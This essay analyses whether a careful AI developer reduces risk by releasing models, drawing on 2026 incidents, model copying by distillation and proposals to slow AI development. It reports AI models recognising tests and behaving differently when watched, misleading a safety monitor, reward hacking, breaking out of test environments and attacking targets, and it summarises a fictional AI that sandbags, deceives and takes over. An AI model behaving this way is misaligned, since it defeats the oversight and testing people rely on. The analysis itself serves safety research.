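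Safeguards complicate the comparison further because users rarely get a model without them. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its general-release models, separate programs that detect hacking attempts, would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face. A developer with the less aligned model could therefore still have the safer product. Safeguards can also differ between products built on the same technology. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5, which is available only to invited organisations working on cyber defence, lacks the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

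Some safeguards depend on the model they oversee. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews other models' work after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### When the models suspect a test

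Anthropic's later models may have attacked less because they suspected a test. In the AISI scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models, which attacked far less, did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at noticing a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more often than it would have if it had thought the targets were real, since it stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated.

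Models' suspicion that they are being tested has kept rising. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in another AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Safety tests could be much weaker evidence if a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 test runs. If the runs are a fair sample of its behaviour in real use, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 3% of the time. But suppose it suspects a test in 96 of the runs and always behaves well when it does. Then we have just four runs as evidence of its behaviour in real use, and we can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than 53% of the time. This is the worst case, since a model that suspects a test may still act as it otherwise would.

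That uncertainty also affects comparisons between models. A rival's model that rarely suspects a test and misbehaves in ten of 100 runs would look worse than the first model, but it might be much safer in use. Comparing the two requires correcting for an unknown bias in each model's results, and the measured rates of suspicion suggest that these biases can differ a lot.

### Whether a comparison needs less evidence

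Defenders of the comparative argument can reply that they need only show which model is safer, which does take less evidence than showing that a model is safe. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than 20% of the time, a developer needs 14 representative runs without a failure. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.01%, it needs about 30,000. So if a rival's model is known to misbehave at least 20% of the time, a developer could show with very little testing that its own is safer.

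This argument depends on the test results being representative. Failed tests can show that the rival's model is at least somewhat dangerous. But the careful developer has to rely on passed tests to show that its own model is not very dangerous, and a less demanding target does not help if the model passes only because it recognised the test.

The reply works best when the two models are about equally likely to recognise a test and react in the same way, because the biases then roughly cancel. It also works when the rival has serious, visible faults, such as releasing a model with no safeguards or leaving it easy to steal, because outsiders can check those without relying on how the model behaves in a test. But the comparison that usually matters is with the rival's *next* model, and that has to be a forecast. AISI, for example, could test Mythos 5 against its competitors only after Anthropic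 had released it.

Correctly identifying the safer model may not be enough to justify deploying it. In the worked example, deploying a model four times safer than the rival's still raised the total risk when it displaced the rival only slightly. Anthropic's experience with the two versions of Mythos 5 suggests that such a safety margin is hard to measure. The company had full access to both versions, far more than it has to a competitor's model. Its tests ranked them correctly, but the difference looked like noise.

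The ranking matters least if the models share the same faults. Developers train their models in similar ways, rewarding them for completing tasks, and some tasks have flaws that a model can exploit to earn the reward dishonestly, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to break out of test environments. When it trained a version of Opus 4.8 to hack rewards, the model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while no released Claude model did so. OpenAI's finding about its own training suggests a related cause. The evidence is indirect, and training doesn't make all models equally bad, since the rates in the AISI scenarios run from 0% to 60%. But those scenarios test faults that developers now know about and are trying to fix. A fault that nobody has discovered is more likely to be present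 in every company's models.

If the two models share faults, deploying the second adds less danger, but displacing the rival's model also reduces risk less. Suppose the careful developer's model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same as the rival's, rather than 5%, and both would fail in exactly the same circumstances. Deploying then carries a 20% risk no matter how many of the rival's customers the developer wins, because at least one of the models is always in use. Abstaining carries an 18% risk, because there is a 10% chance that the rival won't deploy either.

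## Rivals that copy released models

According to the comparative argument, a safer model reduces risk if it keeps a more dangerous one out of use. The worked example used an invented number for this displacement, *q* − *r*. The real value could be negative, because a rival can train its own model on a released model's answers. If releasing the safer model raised the rival's chance of deploying from 90% to 95%, the risk in the worked example would be 23%, compared with 18% for abstaining.

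### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer collects a large set of questions and tasks, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones, often using another model's scores, and trains the student on the rest. For each saved question *x* and answer *y*, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the student assigns to that answer. With enough examples, the student acquires some of the teacher's skill, even on new questions.

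Distillation can work with a fairly small number of examples. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model that costs less to run, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still requires a lot of computing power.

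Copiers especially want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic measured how much this reasoning helps them by distilling Claude itself. The journalist 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Claude now gives customers only the summaries, which makes copying less rewarding, but copiers can evidently still get a capable model.

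The student model learns from the saved questions and answers, and most of a careful developer's safety work isn't in them. The copier doesn't get the classifiers that block dangerous requests or the staff who close suspicious accounts. Claude's tendency to refuse is part of the model, but a copier can ask mainly about programming and delete any refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the saved exchanges rarely mention either, because better general reasoning improves performance at almost everything.

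Some good behaviour presumably also transfers, since a student trained on honest answers is being trained to answer honestly. But nobody can rely on that without testing the student, because the teacher's test results are evidence about a different model. Anthropic struggled to tell two versions of its own Mythos 5 apart.

### How much the copying explains

Anthropic published its first figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is direct evidence that rivals use new releases as training material, although it doesn't show how much MiniMax's own model improved.

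By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and published totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column of the table converts them to rough daily averages.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
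| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

Alibaba also had Claude help build training environments and research new model designs, and Zhipu had it score training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own, which Moonshot did almost 300,000 times in ten days. Claude was therefore helping these rivals keep their customers.

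In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published an advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after mid-2025, when the original R1 and V3 were already public. The agencies may have meant later updates to the DeepSeek models, but the list can't establish how much copying contributed to R1.

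China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. AsiaOne reports that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later named SenseTime as one of the seven companies.

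The defence is right that distillation is a legitimate technique, and American companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic and the American agencies also call it legitimate, but they object to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of terms. That distinction matters in court but hardly affects the comparative argument, because a copy made with permission could lack the same safeguards.

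People who know the industry disagree about how much copying has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with US models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's totals cover only what the companies collected, so they don't show how much the companies gained from it.

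If the American agencies are right, these companies depend on American releases, and holding models back would slow them down. That weakens the comparative argument's premise that a rival will deploy anyway. The Shanghai researchers also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If the two insiders are right, Chinese companies would deploy strong models even if they couldn't copy Claude. Releasing Claude would then do less harm, but it would do good only if Claude won users away from those models.

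### Chinese models in American companies

American businesses have been adopting Chinese models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees found that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

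IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

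Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. They download the models, and Airbnb runs its versions on servers in the United States. Alibaba would therefore lose no payments if Airbnb switched from Qwen to Claude. This undermines one of the main arguments that a release displaces a rival, which is that it takes revenue the rival would spend on its next model. That could change, since some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But even losing revenue might not stop the leading Chinese developers, which the House committees say sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing power.

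In China itself, Anthropic could hardly take customers from anyone, because it doesn't sell Claude there.

Wider usage data suggest the same thing but are hard to interpret. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, found that Qwen had the largest family of models on Hugging Face. The News reports that the commission also found that Chinese models dominate the usage rankings there and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Hugging Face can count downloads but not what people do with a model afterwards, and OpenRouter's data cover only its own traffic. Neither would show that a company bought Claude directly from Anthropic when it might otherwise have used Qwen.

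These companies can use Chinese and American models side by side, whereas the worked example assumed that the rival's deployment either happens or doesn't. A better Claude might take over some of the Chinese models' work, which would reduce the danger if the main worry is a misaligned model acting inside many businesses. It would do little about misuse, since an attacker needs only one copy. The House committees cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker could still have used that model if every bank in the country had been Anthropic's customer.

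The committees also concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance, and they want someone to build one. A careful developer that built one would probably displace more Chinese models than Claude can, because it would offer what Airbnb and DoorDash were looking for. But releasing the weights would also make the developer's own model more dangerous, because the developer could not recall it and, according to the committees, stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model costs only a few thousand dollars.

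### Releasing to fewer people

If Anthropic kept a model inside the company, rivals could not distill it. Anthropic could still study the model and publish what it learned about safety, as it did with the first Claude in 2022. But it would have no sales to pay for the research and would win no customers from rivals.

Restricted release is a compromise, and Mythos is the best test of it so far. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill the restricted Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, and all the campaigns it found targeted models on general sale. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The restriction may have given defenders those five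 months to fix their software, but it did not keep the capability from the public for long.

Zhipu seems to have made part of that progress by copying other models. While preparing GLM-5.3, it first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best model on general sale. Fable's extra safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu turned instead to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from Anthropic, the careful developer in this case. Zhipu's employees thought both were less well protected. However, the American agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

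Better defences might let a developer keep the income from a general release while giving copiers less data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The copiers had been paying customers, and Anthropic reports that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning them away. It acknowledges that this loss gives developers a reason to do nothing, and that copiers can move to a less protected model. Defences therefore achieve much less when one company adopts them than when the whole industry does, and the same is true of restraint in deployment.

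Even a release that rivals cannot copy shows them that a capability is possible and gives them a benchmark for their own models. Announcing a restricted model and publishing its test results reveals part of the same information.

Staying ahead of the copiers does not necessarily displace them. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. A rival that stays five months behind a fast-moving leader still becomes more dangerous every month. The same problem weakens the proposal for lighter checks on models behind the frontier.

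### What would measure displacement

Anthropic's count of exchanges measures attempts to copy, and download counts measure interest in a model. Measuring displacement would require comparing what happens when a careful developer releases a model with what would have happened without the release.

Some of that evidence probably exists. OpenRouter can see whether its users leave Chinese models in the weeks after a new Claude release. DoorDash and Airbnb know which models they compared before choosing, and the House committees obtained internal evaluation records during their investigation. Such records might show which model a company would have picked if its first choice had been unavailable.

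Researchers could directly test how copying affects a rival's capability. They could take an open-weight model such as Qwen and train one version with Claude's answers and another on the same tasks without them. Anthropic's comparison of full and summarised reasoning is close to this, but it measures the value of hiding the reasoning, not the total value of access to Claude. Only Alibaba or DeepSeek could say whether a competitor's release had ever made them bring forward, delay or cancel one of their own.

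These organisations have commercial reasons to keep such records private, and Anthropic also has a stake in the answer. Anthropic could still start by publishing how many of its new customers previously ran an open-weight model, and how many of those have since stopped using it.

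## The slowdowns of 2026 and what they cost

If a careful developer's releases displace its rivals' models, then it should lose customers or part of its lead when it holds back. There is now some evidence on whether this happens, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down during 2026, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### What stopped and what carried on

In the table below, pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.

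| Dates | Developer | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic | Sale of its two most advanced models | Government order under export controls |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL training on its latest models meant for deployment | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its next model was a dangerous hacker |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
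| Announced 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Too great a tendency to unauthorised behaviour |
| Announced 30 November, no end date | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse were not good enough |
| November to January at the earliest | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | More time for security and alignment |
| First 14 days of each new frontier model | Anthropic | Use of the model in capabilities research | A trial of a rule it wants in law |

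OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August slowdown in most detail. The company spent the two weeks attacking its own research systems to find weaknesses and extending its monitoring. Afterwards, its largest planned RL run stayed on hold, as did much of the work on Astra, the model it suspected of reaching the Critical threshold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only cost it quantified was that of the new monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI will not pass this expense on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

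The September pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates. During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against the risk of it taking unauthorised actions. Of the cases listed, this comes closest to a developer rejecting the comparative argument in practice, because OpenAI had a model ready to sell while competitors were selling theirs.

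Anthropic's training delay followed no particular incident, according to Amodei. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens in previous months. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The delay will continue if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

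The six-week delay applies to training, though some headlines described it as a delay in releasing a model. The hold on releases is separate, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that it has already pushed back some launches. Anthropic also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while testing it further.

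Neither company stopped trying to make its models more capable, so these cases can show what a company loses through a short or partial slowdown, but they give very little evidence about what would happen to a company that dropped out.

### What customers, investors and rivals did

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers over the August pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But customers notice a pause in training only if the next model arrives late or turns out worse, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra would have come out without the pause.

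Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after its announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Shareholders may still have seen danger in a six-week delay, because other news could have raised the price. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. In his essay, Amodei also called for laws that would slow every company down, which would benefit the company in the lead.

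The June order ought to be the most informative case. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the two models. For 19 days, anyone who relied on them had to use something else, for reasons unrelated to the models' quality or price, which economists would call a natural experiment. If most of those customers switched to another Claude model, Anthropic's best models had been displacing mainly its own products. If they went to a less careful developer and stayed there, that would be the best evidence yet for the comparative argument. Anthropic's sales records could show which happened, but no figures are public.

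Restraint did not spread to rivals at first. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, but three months later it was delaying its own training. Both companies were responding to the same summer of incidents, not to each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) told every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face breach had been its own.

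Anthropic lost less time relative to OpenAI because their delays overlapped. A lead shrinks only by the difference between two companies' delays, and OpenAI's two training pauses had already lasted about 25 days in total.

A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything, since it might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. The timing fits, since Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November. Another commenter replied that faking so public a pause would be egregious and that someone would blow the whistle. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could check.

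### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic has risked nearly half of a typical lead over its American rivals.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a far lower estimate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, the median across a wide range of assumptions. The group uses a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to project when certain milestones will arrive with and without a given policy. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

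The estimate is so small mainly because research continues. Anthropic will start its next training run six weeks late but with six more weeks of ideas and experiments, so the resulting model should be better than the one it would have trained in November. The group's estimates are much larger for a waiting period, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to help develop the next one.

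| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing a training run causes a single delay, but a waiting period applies to every new model, and each model that starts research late also delays the models it would have helped build. Those figures depend on a strict rule, though. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

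Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may release its next model six weeks late and lose sales to competitors that release first, while its progress towards dangerous AI slips by a few days. The comparative argument is about the second delay. Three days is about 3% of a three-month lead, so Anthropic would keep nearly all of it. But by the same estimate, the rest of the world gets only three more days to prepare, so the value of the delay depends almost entirely on what Anthropic does with the time.

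The estimate covers only the timing of capabilities, so it leaves out any improvement in alignment and any reduction in the chance that someone steals the model. It counts the training delay but not the effect of 100 or more people stopping work on capabilities. It also leaves out the signal to other companies, which could matter more than the other omissions. If OpenAI and Google copied the 14-day wait, the gain would be weeks, whereas a wait by Anthropic alone delays the field only until the next company catches up. The signal could also prompt rivals to speed up, since some labs in Gan's model of several competitors do so when one slows down.

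Some rough arithmetic shows why the choice between six weeks and three days matters. The same LessWrong discussion includes a defence of Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and only 60% of the time if somebody else does. Dropping out would then raise the risk to 40%, which makes it a bad bet. If Anthropic has a 60% chance of being first, a number invented for this example, the total risk if it stays in the race is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40%, or 28%.

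If Anthropic delays instead of dropping out, and the extra work cuts its own risk from 20% to 19%, the total risk stays below 28% as long as its chance of being first remains above about 57%. Reducing its risk by one percentage point is therefore worth losing almost three points of that chance. A three-day delay would surely lower the chance by less. A setback that really lasted six weeks could easily lower it by more, since the companies are only a few months apart, and would have to reduce risk further to be worthwhile. Someone who accepts the comparative argument's numbers should still welcome short delays, provided the developer has useful work to do in that time.

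### A vote in a work of fiction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which Lifland helped write, is a fictional story meant to make a forecast concrete. It includes a decision much like the one in the comparative argument, but with higher stakes than any company has yet faced.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that does most of its research. By October 2027, the company's safety staff have noticed that Agent-4 performs better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Neither finding proves that Agent-4 is misaligned. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is about two months behind, and a committee of company executives and government officials must vote on whether to keep using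 Agent-4.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and the company retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, investigators catch it working against the company, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company returns to an older system and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

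Kokotajlo and colleagues chose both endings, so neither is evidence that caution works. In the second ending, caution also sets OpenBrain back less than it otherwise would, because the US government gives it its American competitors' computing power and it can start again without losing first place. The story is still useful because it separates two questions that the comparative argument treats as one, whether the rival is dangerous and whether deploying one's own AI would help. The committee members who want to continue are right about DeepCent, which is close behind and has a misaligned AI, but this doesn't help them because their own AI is misaligned too.

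The vote also shows that restricting Agent-4 would slow OpenBrain immediately, because Agent-4 is doing the research, whereas postponing a training run would not. The closest Anthropic has come to such a restriction is its 14-day wait, and OpenBrain would need much longer to investigate.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

If restraint is a problem because rivals carry on, the obvious remedy is to bind them as well. This idea takes its name from *Pacing the Frontier*, a July petition from employees of frontier AI companies. Altman raised the possibility of a joint voluntary pause with other companies at a staff meeting before 11 September, although Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach.

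Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would follow Anthropic in hosting embedded evaluators, much as banks sometimes have regulators working inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

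He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those dangers with 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two. He wants that time soon because he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

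By November Amodei was proposing legislation, and the main disagreement is about what it should limit. He is open to capping the computing power companies use for AI research, but prefers to block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. Companies would then have a reason to make their models safer, because safer models could be trained or deployed sooner. Lifland prefers the cap because he thinks the science of risk assessment is so poor that disputes about whether a particular model is safe enough are unavoidable.

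That objection is especially strong for unconfirmed models, because nobody can show that they are safe enough. Regulators can measure computing power without settling whether a model is safe enough. But a cap treats careful and careless companies alike, so it doesn't provide the incentive that Amodei wants.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Jakub Pachocki had suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text.

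To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each word that came next, averages −log *p* over the text, and raises *e* to that average. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower is better, so an agreed limit would set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model and the same text can check.

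Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text. This push worries me most about the proposal, because Anthropic suspects that flawed rewards in this kind of training taught its models to break out of test environments. A badly chosen limit could therefore lead companies to build more dangerous agents, even if those agents were worse at predicting text.

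### China and verification

An agreement among American companies would still leave out authoritarian states, the rivals Amodei fears most. He wants to keep restricting China's access to chips while talking to it about safety. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but by his own estimate American models usually lead by only 6 to 12 months. To get the extra time, the United States would have to slow China down, reach an agreement with it, or give up the lead.

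Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to hold China back. But he doubts that Anthropic needs to be in front. Its pursuit of the lead also makes everyone else go faster, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still pull others towards better safety practices when it isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. If Mowshowitz is right, a delay that put Anthropic behind a rival would take away only part of its influence.

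Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will require slower progress for many years, longer than any lead the United States could have. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

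The order matters because China has little reason to believe a country that asks for restraint while racing ahead. But pausing first for six months of talks that then failed would use up between half and all of a 6-to-12-month lead, if Chinese developers kept up their pace. Whether they could depends on how much they rely on copying American models. People who believe that copying explains most of China's progress should therefore be less afraid of a pause, although they often use the same belief to argue for urgency.

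The need to defend against other people's AI is another common reason for not slowing down. Pachocki accepts that the world will need powerful, aligned AI for defence, but writes that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI now says it will argue for international ways to decide when development should slow or stop.

Any such agreement needs a way to detect cheating. Embedded evaluators could do this in American companies, and Amodei describes them as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. China would have to accept something similar, but so far the two governments have got no further than a hotline for reporting incidents. Inspectors would probably find large training runs easier to detect than small experiments, because large runs use so much computing power for so long. But Anthropic has continued small experiments during its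 own delay, which is a large part of why six weeks of delay may shrink to three days. A treaty that covered only large training runs would leave the same gap, because small experiments could continue.
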